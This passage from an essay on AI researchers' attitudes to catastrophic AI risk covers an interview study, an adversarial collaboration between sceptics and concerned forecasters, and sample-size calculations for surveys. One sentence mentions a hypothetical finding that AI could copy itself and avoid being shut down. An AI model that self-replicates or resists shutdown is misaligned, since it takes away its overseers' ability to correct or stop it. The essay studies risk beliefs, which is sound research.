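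These researchers were evidently willing to consider the subject, which counts against the idea that most of them avoid it. But Gates had no comparison group, the lasting effects weren't necessarily increases in worry, and some people may have just been polite. Many also believed that companies or governments were already handling the problem. That belief would suit someone who wanted to keep working without guilt, but it is also a normal assumption about a field outside one's specialty.

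Gates's approach could become a proper experiment if half of the researchers, chosen at random, had an interview on another subject. The approach might also solve the dropout problem, since 95% of interviewees replied when Gates's team contacted them again, compared with 24% of the 2016 ESPAI respondents.

### Eight weeks of argument

The most intensive attempt to resolve the disagreement hardly changed anyone's mind. It followed up the 2022 tournament with an adversarial collaboration, a project that opponents in a dispute design or carry out together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants worked on it for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the study in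 Risk Analysis as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

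Many participants said that their small changes had nothing to do with the arguments. Ignorance doesn't explain this well, because each group could summarise the other's case well. Nor does a wish to protect a career in AI, because nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, not AI specialists. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust arguments with many steps. So people can study the case for AI risk for weeks and reject it without having a career in AI to protect.

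The institute mentions motivated thinking as one possible reason for the deadlock, but does not say on which side. One commenter thought the concerned group had more to lose, because its members would be among the most important people in history if they were right. Deadlock is also common in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that only about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said their beliefs had changed, while 24% said they had not and about 41% said it was complicated.

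The project required participants to say in advance which events by 2030 would change their estimates, and by how much. The sceptics, for instance, said they would worry more if METR or a similar group found that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Asking AI researchers for such predictions could make a good test of defensiveness. Experimenters could compare how much each person's estimate later changed with how much that person had predicted it would, and the prediction already allows for what the person believed beforehand. Defensive researchers should change their estimates less than they predicted after alarming news, but as much as they predicted after reassuring news. However, real events seldom match a prediction exactly, so an honest person could also find reasons not to change their estimate.

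### How many people a study needs

Suppose 35% of industry researchers and 40% of academics are concerned about catastrophic risk, and we want an 80% chance of finding the difference significant at the 5% level. The number of people needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.35 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.60) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the gap. Unequal groups are less efficient, but a very large group can partly make up for a small one. The table shows the chance that samples of the available sizes would detect this 5-point gap. The industry numbers for ESPAI and the UCL survey are the estimates from the comparison of employers.

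| Sample | Industry | Comparison group | Chance of detecting the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 14 | 55 academics | 6% |
| LEAP, five leading companies | 20 | 319 other experts | 7% |
| Michael and colleagues | 72 | 239 academics | 12% |
| ESPAI, overall-impact question | 270 | 2,434 others | 37% |
| UCL survey | 980 | 3,280 academics | 82% |

Only the UCL survey was large enough, and it lacked a suitable question. A large enough sample would be even harder to get from frontier staff. At a 10% response rate, 1,470 answers would require inviting 14,700 people, over 90% of all the staff LinkedIn listed for Anthropic and OpenAI in July 2026. Detecting a 10-point gap, between 30% and 40%, would require only about 350 people per group.

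Random assignment uses the same respondents much more efficiently because it splits them into two equal groups. If AI Impacts had randomly raised the threat for half of the 2,704 people who answered ESPAI's overall-impact question, it would have had a 77% chance of detecting a fall in concern from 40% to 35%, twice its chance of detecting an equal gap between industry and academia. The result would also be much better evidence of a motive.

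Showing that the threat affects AI researchers more than physicists would be harder. Detecting a 5-point difference between its effects on the two professions would take about 2,900 people in each of four groups, or nearly 12,000 in all. For comparison, *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, 2025) reports two studies, with 6,181 people in total, on whether political groups differ in how they respond to evidence. Detecting a 15-point difference between the threat's effects would take about 330 people in each group.
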